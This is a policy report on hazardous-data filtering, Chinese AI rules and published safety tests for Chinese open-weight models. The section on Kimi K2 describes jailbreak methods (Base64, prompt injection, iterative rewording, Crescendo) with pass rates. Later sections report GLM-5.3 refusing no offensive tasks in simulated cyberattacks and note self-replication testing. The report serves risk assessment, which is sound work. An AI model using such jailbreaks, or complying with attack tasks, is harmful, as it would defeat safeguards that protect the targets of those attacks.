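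Quality filters select for good writing, and the most useful hazardous documents are often well written. Suppose, with invented figures, that a web crawl contains 1,000 pages that could help someone make a toxin: 950 confused forum posts and 50 scientific papers. A quality filter that keeps 2% of the posts and 60% of the papers leaves 19 posts and 30 papers. It has removed 95% of the hazardous pages but kept most of those a competent reader would want. The filter may even improve what the model learns about making toxins by removing wrong instructions.

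Some of the steps that developers describe also make accidental removal of hazardous material less likely. Z.ai uses a knowledge classifier to keep fact-rich pages that a quality score alone would have discarded, and its description of the classifier does not distinguish facts about chemical weapons from harmless ones. DeepSeek prioritizes scientific papers, which increases the share of documents that pass quality filters most easily. Developers of very large models also have some reason to filter less strictly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found in its experiments that less filtered data could outperform filtered data, but only when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. If companies act on that result, filtering will accidentally remove less of the hazardous material as models grow.

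Removing duplicates, by contrast, might reduce a leaked manual copied across hundreds of sites to a single copy in the corpus. Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which deduplication made models less likely to repeat training text word for word. But the model would still train on the manual once, along with any separate discussions of it.

### How hazardous text can return after filtering

Even a carefully filtered crawl can contain hazardous text written by other models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have indirectly acquired knowledge from other powerful models as a result. Most of those answers were probably harmless, since OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help with weapons. But a filter that excludes particular journals or websites would miss a chatbot's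 summary of an excluded paper on somebody's blog. A classifier that evaluates the text itself would have a better chance of catching the summary.

V4's filter for bulk auto-generated pages should remove some of this material as a side effect, but it might well miss a single answer that someone pasted into a forum thread.

Developers also produce such text themselves. For Kimi K2, Moonshot had a language model rewrite documents in various styles and from various perspectives, to get more learning out of good text without simply repeating it. The model rewrote long documents in segments, which Moonshot then joined, and a further check compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. In a test, an early version of K2 answered 23.76% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original encyclopedia text, 27.39% after ten passes over one rewritten version,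 and 28.94% after one pass over each of ten different rewritten versions. In the actual training, Moonshot rewrote each large collection of knowledge text at most twice.

If a filter has removed the hazardous documents, rewriting the rest should add little risk, because the fidelity check is meant to keep the rewritten text faithful to the source. Without a filter, rewriting would help the model remember hazardous facts as it does other facts. Moonshot lists "unintended toxicity" among the problems that synthetic data still poses. Running a hazard filter both before and after rewriting would be a sensible precaution, but K2's section on pretraining data does not make clear whether Moonshot used one at either point.

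### What evidence would settle the question

An explicit statement from the developer would be the easiest evidence to obtain, and a statement that it used no hazardous-data filter would also be useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering used, which makes it hard to compare developers' results. Evidence from the corpus or the model would be stronger than the developer's word.

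Anyone can search the corpus of a fully open model. A company that wants to keep its data private could let an independent auditor look up a fixed list of hazardous papers and a matched list of harmless papers from the same journals. Islam and Zaman mention an existing tool, Data Portraits, which lets people check whether a text belongs to a corpus. The result would separate the main possibilities fairly well, as would careful tests of the base model:

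| What happened | What an auditor would find in the corpus | What testers would find in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran a hazard filter and didn't report it | Hazardous papers missing, matched harmless papers present | A sharp drop on hazardous questions, normal scores on neighbouring subjects |
| Only a quality filter ran | Poorly written sources missing, papers of both kinds present | No special weakness on hazardous questions |
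| Little filtering of any kind | Both kinds of paper present, with many poor sources | No special weakness on hazardous questions |
| A hazard filter ran, but the material returned | Original papers missing, summaries or rewritten versions present | A smaller drop than the amount removed would suggest |

The tests in the last column work better on base models than on finished assistants, because the developer hasn't yet trained base models to refuse. Moonshot published K2's base model along with the finished one, so outsiders can run these tests on the base model without the company's cooperation. To rule out a general weakness in virology, for instance, they should compare K2's answers to questions about making a virus more transmissible with its answers to ordinary questions about how the same virus replicates.

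Testers can also give the model the opening of a hazardous paper and see whether it continues the text word for word. If it reproduces a long passage, that passage was almost certainly in the training data and the developer missed it. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that a filter worked, because models memorise a small part of their training data and deduplication reduces that further.

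Another test is to train the model further on hazardous material and measure how quickly it improves. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), recent studies found that models pretrained on filtered data resist such tampering far better than models that developers tried to fix after training. A model that recovers expert knowledge after a few examples probably had it all along, while one that needs much more new material probably never learned the subject. The test can't show whether that was because of a hazard filter or some other gap in the corpus.

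All the tests of the model are limited because nobody knows exactly which documents produce which abilities. According to the same framework, research has not yet established this or found reliable ways to identify what to filter at scale. A model might answer a hazardous question by combining information from harmless textbooks, and testers would then wrongly conclude that the developer had not filtered the training data. Comparing two closely related models would reduce the problem. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Comparing it with K3.1 Pro, which is built on the same base, can help show what Moonshot's later cyber filter did, but not what the company removed from the pretraining data.

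## What Chinese rules and standards say about dangerous training data

Chinese regulators require companies that offer generative AI to the public to filter their training data. The regulators' list of content to remove consists mostly of political and discriminatory material, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights. Only non-binding guidance calls for leaving out material on weapons. Chinese developers therefore very likely used content-safety filters, even where their technical reports don't mention any, but the rules are weak evidence that any of them removed pathogen research or exploit code.

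### From the 2023 measures to the national standard

The basic regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued jointly with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, they cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must keep illegal and harmful information out of their services' output and are responsible for securing their data sources.

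Those duties are general. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) made them measurable. TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration that writes many of China's technical rules on AI. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the document sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the measures.

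The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually known as GB/T 45654, is a national standard that builds on TC260's document and took effect on 1 November 2025. The agency classes it as a recommended standard, but a company that wants its service registered has good reason to follow it, because the standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, registration and testing.

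Several of the developers know these texts from the inside. Alibaba's cloud company helped to draft both, Zhipu the first and DeepSeek the second.

### How the sampling test works

A provider has to check its data at four points, which are nearly the same in both documents:

1. Before collecting from a source, meaning a website domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, the provider samples it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source.
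2. After collecting, it samples again and discards the source if the share exceeds 5%.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. It tests the result. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must be clean.

This sampling test is a reasonable way to control material that is common on the web, such as pornography or abuse, but a poor way to control rare material, even if the provider's reviewers know what to look for. If, for illustration, one document in 100,000 would help someone make a weapon, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 4% chance of including at least one. If reviewers found one and marked it as a violation, the clean share would still be 99.975%, far above the pass mark.

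The number of documents left behind could be large. DeepSeek-V3's corpus had 14.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 15 billion documents at an assumed 1,000 tokens each. One in 100,000 of those is about 148,000 documents. The automated check of a tenth of the data might cover thousands of them, but the corpus would still pass.

### What the list of hazards leaves out

Both documents use the same list of 31 risks, in five groups.

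| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, violence or pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, breaches of privacy |
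| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for instance in medical services |

"Illegal and unhealthy" content mainly means the first four groups, which contain 29 risks. None of them mentions weapons, pathogens, toxic chemicals or malware. A strict regulator could classify a bomb-making manual as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or harming health, and the first group ends with a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. A peer-reviewed paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is much harder to include, because it is lawful to publish and promotes nothing. Ordinary quality filters also tend to keep such papers.

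The tools that TC260 prescribes follow the same list. A provider's keyword library must contain at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. It does not have to include any about weapons or hacking.

TC260 included a sentence in the general provisions of its 2024 requirements telling providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The committee attached no test or threshold to this instruction, and the 2025 national standard has neither general provisions nor an equivalent sentence.

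The rules on refusals don't fill the gap either. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions covering the first two groups of risks. Providers must have it decline questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. A question about making a nerve agent would presumably count as obviously extreme, but a careful, technical question about one step of the process might not.

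A requirement to remove weapons material could still exist in a companion standard, GB/T 45652, which covers pretraining and fine-tuning data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no full public copy when it published the translation.

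### The guidance that does mention weapons

The clearest instruction is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which asks developers to be strict in choosing training data and to leave out "sensitive data" on dangerous subjects, among them missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This amounts to hazardous-data filtering, though the framework does not call it that. TC260 published the framework in September 2024, more than two years before Moonshot and Tencent announced their filters for cyber material.

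The instruction to exclude sensitive data does not name cyber among its fields, although TC260 warns elsewhere in the framework that AI could help people design cyber weapons. "Sensitive data" could mean any text that would help a weapon maker, or only secret and restricted information. A table at the end of the framework matches risks with countermeasures, and it pairs the exclusion clause with improper training content and data leakage. For the misuse of dual-use technology, the table lists limits on services and tracing of how people use them, which a host can apply but a publisher of weights cannot. This suggests that TC260 worried about leaks at least as much as about what a model might teach its users, though the table is weak evidence of its intentions.

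The framework is non-binding guidance, according to Mark (2024) in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a note for the law firm Haynes Boone. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) confirm in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that it isn't a binding regulatory document.

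Version 2.0 repeats the call to exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data and describes the danger more fully. According to Sheehan and Singer, it warns that terrorists could acquire weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents while it answers. Filtering the training data does not stop a system from retrieving such documents later. Version 2.0 also recognises that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but the only countermeasure it proposes is a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does not address deliberate misuse.

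The guidance may matter more than its legal status implies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the first framework, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, which cover labelling AI-generated content, are already in effect. But the national standard that appeared in April 2025, seven months after the first framework, does not include the weapons clause, though it was an obvious opportunity to make the clause a requirement. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and the list of 31 risks is consistent with that.

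### Voluntary commitments

TC260's framework also encourages industry associations to write conventions that go beyond the regulations. Chinese firms have signed at least two sets of safety commitments. Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to be open about how they apply it, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which call for transparency about what models can and can't do.

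Both promises cover some kind of disclosure, but a company could keep either one by describing its risk procedures and its models' abilities, without reporting what it had removed from its training data. The Seoul text's exception for commercial information would also give a company an easy reason not to report this.

### Published weights and public services

TC260's 2024 document and the 2025 national standard both regulate services. They define a provider as someone who offers content generation through interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces "etc.", and neither mentions published weights. A company that only uploads weights isn't obviously a provider, although regulators could interpret the "etc." to include it. The 2024 definition covers only services to the public within China. The 2025 definition no longer mentions China but still refers to services to the public.

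The national standard includes rules for models that run on a user's own device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, push security updates, and include a module that reviews what the model generates. These rules suit an assistant built into a phone, because the manufacturer keeps a connection to the device. Nobody can enforce them on someone who has downloaded only the model's weights and runs them offline.

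The rules still affect open-weight models indirectly. DeepSeek, for instance, runs a public chat service and also publishes model weights. If it uses the same model for both, it has to clean the training data for the service, and the published copy benefits too. The service's other safeguards, such as checking what users type and suspending those who repeatedly enter illegal content, do not carry over to the published copy.

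In 2024 TC260 also required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to use one that the developer had filed with the regulator. That gave developers who wanted Chinese businesses to adopt their open models another reason to comply, but the 2025 standard doesn't repeat the requirement. The 2024 requirement never applied to a person abroad who runs the model privately.

Under TC260's requirements, a provider submits a detailed report when it files its service with the regulator. The report includes an assessment against every provision, with supporting evidence. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal matters must sign it. A provider that fails a provision can explain why and describe how it plans to comply.

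Neither document requires the provider to publish this report. Both require much less public disclosure: who the service is for, its limitations, a summary of the models and algorithms, and what personal data it collects. A foreign hospital that downloads Qwen therefore cannot use these rules to find out what Alibaba told the regulator about its training data.

### The export proposal and the debate over open releases

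President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source. Webster cautions that this was not an unconditional endorsement, since Xi also called in the same speech for "security and controllability" and better measures against loss of control. He argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time, so officials must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

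Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped to fund, is built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, on Qwen.

However, capable models might become too dangerous to release openly. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might reach the same conclusion as the United States as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of the strongest closed ones. The Wire China also suggested in July that limits on open weights might now be necessary.

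Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber threats to China's own interests would change Beijing's mind. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely.

Events since then fit that guess. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of large language models that officials consider "world-leading". The cyber filters in the latest models from Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba came after this proposal, and Alibaba also withheld its flagship's weights. The proposal was still a draft in November.

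If the ministry adopts the draft, the main question for open-weight developers will be whether putting weights online counts as an export. It plausibly should, because anyone abroad can download them, but the reported outline doesn't settle this. The draft concerns what a model can do, so developers could comply by filtering the training data, training the model less on attack tasks or keeping the weights private. None of these would require them to tell the public what they had removed. The reported categories also don't mention biology or chemistry, the fields where TC260's guidance asks for data to be excluded.

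Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research group TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls. This motive differs from preventing misuse, and a government protecting an asset may want its companies to reveal less about it.

Other initiatives are at an earlier stage:

- **Safety standards.** In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. Ding and Anderson report that an official there also said China intends to build in security measures while models are being developed. Filtering would fit that aim, but these are statements of intent and don't yet require anything.
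- **Open-model rules.** According to Homeland Security Newswire, the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. This is the most promising place for a disclosure requirement, because it would apply to the publisher of the weights and not only to the host of a service.
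- **Clearance for global deployment.** The News International has carried a headline saying that China cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, for global deployment. A headline is too little to establish which models officials approved, whether they considered published weights or only hosted services, and whether they looked at training data at all. It does suggest that officials have begun to approve overseas deployment company by company.

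### Whether regulation makes disclosure unnecessary

A defender of the Chinese developers could argue that they don't need to explain themselves to foreigners because they already answer to a state that sets numerical limits on bad training data and can stop a release. This is a good argument for pornography or political content, because the rules are detailed and the companies helped write them.

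The argument mostly fails for weapons and hacking material, because the measurable requirements don't cover those subjects and the guidance that covers some of them is optional. The measurable requirements may also be loosely enforced. In a note on its translation of the national standard, CSET writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

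Regulators may well ask for more in private than they put in writing. An official reviewing a filing could ask about biological weapons data, and a company that wants approval would probably cooperate. If that happens, some developers have removed more dangerous data than their reports suggest, but people who download the weights can't rely on filtering that isn't disclosed.

The existing rules also weaken the complaint that disclosure would be a heavy burden. A company that follows the national standard already records which sources it rejected and what share of its samples failed. If it added weapons and attack material to its classifiers, it could publish the same kinds of figures for those subjects with little extra work.

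## Which risk tests the developers publish

Chinese developers' regulatory filings are private, so outsiders depend on the risk tests that developers choose to publish. Most of these tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and few measure how much it could help with a serious attack. The clearest exception is from Z.ai, which in August 2026 published GLM-5.3's scores on tests of finding and exploiting security flaws. The safety tests published for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1 do not measure how much the models could help with biological or chemical weapons.

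### How the two kinds of test differ

A refusal test measures how often a model complies with requests, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what it knows or can do, so a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. Dombrowski and colleagues ran both kinds of test on models from the Llama and Qwen families. For refusals, they generated 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had another AI model judge whether each answer complied. For capability, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. They took whichever of the options A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even from a model that would have refused in words.

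Multiple-choice tests are only a proxy for dangerous capabilities, because picking the right option is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. However, developers can easily run these tests before release.

### Refusal tests from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek

Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5 includes a brief safety evaluation. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, it shows that the models rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. They believe Alibaba ran the tests without trying jailbreaks or altering the weights. The tested subjects are close to those in China's content rules, and the results show little about how the models would handle a question on pathogens.

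Moonshot published a much fuller set of results in *Kimi K2* in July 2025. It used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts, and had people review the responses. The prompts covered harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. Moonshot ran the same prompts on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for comparison.

It used several kinds of attack as well as plain requests. Some prompts were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Others used prompt injection, which adds text meant to override the model's instructions. In an iterative jailbreak, software rewords a request after each failure. In a Crescendo attack, a harmless conversation leads step by step to the harmful request. The table gives the percentage of responses in the crime category that passed.

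| Attack | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 99.6 | 95.5 | 99.2 |
| Base64 | 97.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 98.5 |
| Prompt injection | 75.8 | 91.7 | 69.7 | 98.5 |
| Iterative jailbreak | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Crescendo | 56.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 59.1 |

The four models perform similarly on plain requests, so a developer that reports only those results, as Alibaba seems to have done for Qwen2.5, leaves out most of what a reader needs. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing figures in which its own model, K2, fails more than 40% of the time. K2 did even worse in the security category, where it passed 43.9% of iterative jailbreak tests, compared with 78.0% for Qwen3.

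The crime category covers eleven topics, including chemical and biological weapons, copyright violations and illegal drugs. Moonshot gives no separate score for chemical and biological weapons. It generated three prompts per topic for each kind of attack, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. If every topic had six prompts, a model could fail all six on chemical and biological weapons and still pass 91% of the category's prompts.

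A model can also pass without refusing. Moonshot warns that prompts can lose their meaning after several rounds of rewriting, making the responses less meaningful too. The high Base64 scores may have a similar cause, since a model that fails to decode a request also passes. Moonshot instead takes these scores as a sign that encoding hardly affects the models' robustness.

In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1 or any other model. That September, Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper with a safety analysis. DeepSeek had tested R1 on public and in-house sets of safety questions, in many languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and as superior once its risk-control system was added. That system runs outside the model, so the moderate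 rating applies to a downloaded copy.

DeepSeek also acknowledged in the Nature paper that a jailbroken R1 could give workable recipes for explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such answers more practical. But it did not measure this danger in a way that readers could compare across models. Peer review may have prompted some of the new material, which would suggest that the company can produce such an analysis when someone with leverage asks. DeepSeek's report on the much more capable V4 has no chapter on safety.

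### Z.ai's cyber scores

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared Z.ai's published results with CAISI's own, by subject. It found that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capability, safeguards or agent security (how well a model resists hijacking by instructions planted in emails or documents). Z.ai had reported coding results, and described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks.

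Some of the missing figures appeared in August in *GLM-5.3*, the model card that Z.ai published with the next model's weights. It covers three cyber benchmarks and includes GLM-5.2 for comparison:

- **CyberGym** tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on its 1,507 tasks and GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%.
- **ExploitGym** has 869 tasks in exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 completed 130 of them within six hours each, against 39 for GLM-5.2.
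- **ExploitBench** measures how far a model gets towards a full attack on 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, which is close to the 21.4% that CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2.

This is dangerous-capability testing, and Z.ai explains the settings in enough detail for others to try to repeat it. The agreement with CAISI also gives some reason to trust the numbers. Z.ai's CyberGym table also gives rivals' scores: 83.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 80.0% for Kimi K3 and 78.5% for Qwen3.8-Max.

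The comparisons with rivals on ExploitGym need more care because Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's text-generation speed, assuming 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could therefore write almost three times as much in the same nominal six hours. Kimi K3 completed 70 tasks, and some of the gap with GLM-5.3 may reflect slower service rather than less skill. An attacker running a private copy could let it work for longer.

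GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2, so a developer can't rely on a capability test of one release when it publishes the next, even if both use the same base model. Z.ai describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts can be true if this practice improved exploitation more than Z.ai had planned.

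Z.ai lists the cyber scores in the same table as its coding scores and gives no threshold above which it would withhold a model. It doesn't explain how it decided that GLM-5.3's capability level was acceptable. The card has no results on refusals or other safeguards, and nothing on biology or chemistry.

The record so far, by model, looks like this:

| Developer and model | Published refusal tests | Published dangerous-capability tests |
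|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 | Brief tests on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | None in the safety evaluation |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Five categories, plain requests and four kinds of attack | None in the safety evaluation |
| DeepSeek, R1 (Nature version) | Public and in-house questions, many languages, jailbreaks | None in the safety analysis |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | None | None at release; cyber scores followed in August |
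| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | None on the model card | Three cyber benchmarks |
| Tencent, Hy4 preview | None on the model card | None on the model card |

Tencent's entry refers to an early version of Hy4. Tencent's *Hy4-preview* lists two known limitations, that the model reasons for too long and that it checks its own work too often. Tencent says it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". This approach is a poor way to find dangerous abilities in an open-weight model, though it is reasonable for improving an office assistant.

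### The two-week review of GLM-5.3

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks from 14 August. That day, it opened a website listing security flaws that GLM models had found and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* puts the count at 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and notes that the figure comes from Z.ai, not an independent body.

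Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. In a statement in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said it had used the extra two weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The model card doesn't mention the evaluation, including what Z.ai tested, what its security partners found or what changed as a result. The card gives the same CyberGym score, 84.5%, that Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the review did not change this ability or Z.ai did not repeat the test afterwards.

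GLM-5.3's own licence also requires any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to IT之家. The MIT licence mentioned in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* applies to a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The review requirement gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which are also the most likely to have their own controls. It does not apply to small hosts with no monitoring or hackers with private copies.

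### What an unpublished test can show

Other developers besides Z.ai have tested models without releasing the results. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed person, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for "frontier risks", including their ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published the findings. Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta, an American company, says it evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but does not report its methods or results.

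Some findings are dangerous to publish in full, but outsiders can trust a private test somewhat when the developer visibly gives something up because of it. Z.ai's delay is a modest example, since the company gave up two weeks in a fast-moving market. The test reported at DeepSeek had no such visible consequence, so it is much harder to give the company credit for it.

Outsiders can't tell whether a private test covered the risk that worries them, or how bad a result would have stopped the release. When the security firm Irregular later ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through simulated attacks, the model refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an article from the competing developer Anthropic,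 write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Z.ai's review may have overlooked refusals of this kind, or Z.ai may have seen the same behaviour and deliberately allowed it because it decided that defenders needed a model that would do the work. A one-page summary of the review would have shown which explanation was right.

Such a summary wouldn't need to include anything useful to attackers. Z.ai could have listed the subjects it tested, the number of tasks, whether testers removed the model's refusals first, and what result would have led it to withhold the weights. *GLM-5.3* gives similar detail about Z.ai's coding benchmarks, including time limits and software versions.

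### How outside scorecards rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, as did Meta and xAI, and Alibaba's cloud company got a D-minus. The highest grade was a C-plus, for Anthropic and OpenAI. In the previous edition, in July 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek both got an F.

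Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. In December 2025, it scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, against an average of about 41. OpenAI (35), Meta (31) and xAI (14) were also below average. The index did not cover Moonshot, Z.ai or Tencent.

SaferAI's ratings are the least helpful here. In July 2025, it scored five companies between 18% and 35% on risk management, and none of them was Chinese.

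These developers publish their main technical reports and model cards in English and could describe their safety tests there too, so the common objection that such scorecards reward publishing in English is weaker than it sounds. A better objection is that the scorecards reward companies for writing voluntary policies and reporting on themselves. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its July 2025 edition that self-governance and information sharing are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies in China rely on them less because the state already regulates AI. A careful firm that answers every question from its regulator but publishes nothing could still get a poor grade.

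The scores are therefore a poor guide to how safe a company's models are or how much it tests them in private. They better reflect how much a downloader can find out, whether the model comes from Alibaba or Meta.

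## How much weapons-relevant capability outside testers find

Outside testers have studied the hacking ability of Chinese open-weight models much more thoroughly than their ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. British, American and private testers have all run the models through simulated cyberattacks, and they broadly agree that the best Chinese models trail the strongest American ones by several months and tend to fail partway through long attacks. In biology, the most detailed comparison dates from August 2025 and covers models that their developers have since replaced.

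### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI compared its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, with three Chinese models while deciding whether to publish it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers acted as a well-funded attacker. They trained gpt-oss further until it almost never refused, then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser. They ran DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without extra training, and used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get around refusals.

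| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Chinese models against the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind a biological threat | 80%, for the answer that most experts chose | Kimi K2 about equal |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and explain it briefly | 54%, for an expert at the 80th percentile | DeepSeek-R1-0528 slightly behind |
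| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | All three level, within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in protocols from experts' own lab work that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | All three clearly behind |

The retrained model had a browser, unlike the Chinese models. Without a browser, the downloadable version of gpt-oss had no clear lead, because on most of the tests at least one other open model already scored about as well.

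OpenAI had a reason to find its rivals capable, since that made its own release look less risky. But the test set-up made gpt-oss look more capable by comparison, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what those models could do in the worst case.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests for the same study. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to include.

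One of the four was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in practical laboratory work with viruses. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on matched questions. So in mid-2025 anyone could download a Chinese model that was probably only a few points behind one that outscored most specialists. The published gap is an average across four tests, though, and the gap in virology alone could be larger or smaller.

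OpenAI judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The Chinese models of mid-2025 were probably below that level too, but this judgment is now out of date. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI recorded 81% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 in its December 2025 tables and 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. GPQA tests ordinary science, which overlaps with weapons knowledge but is not the same.

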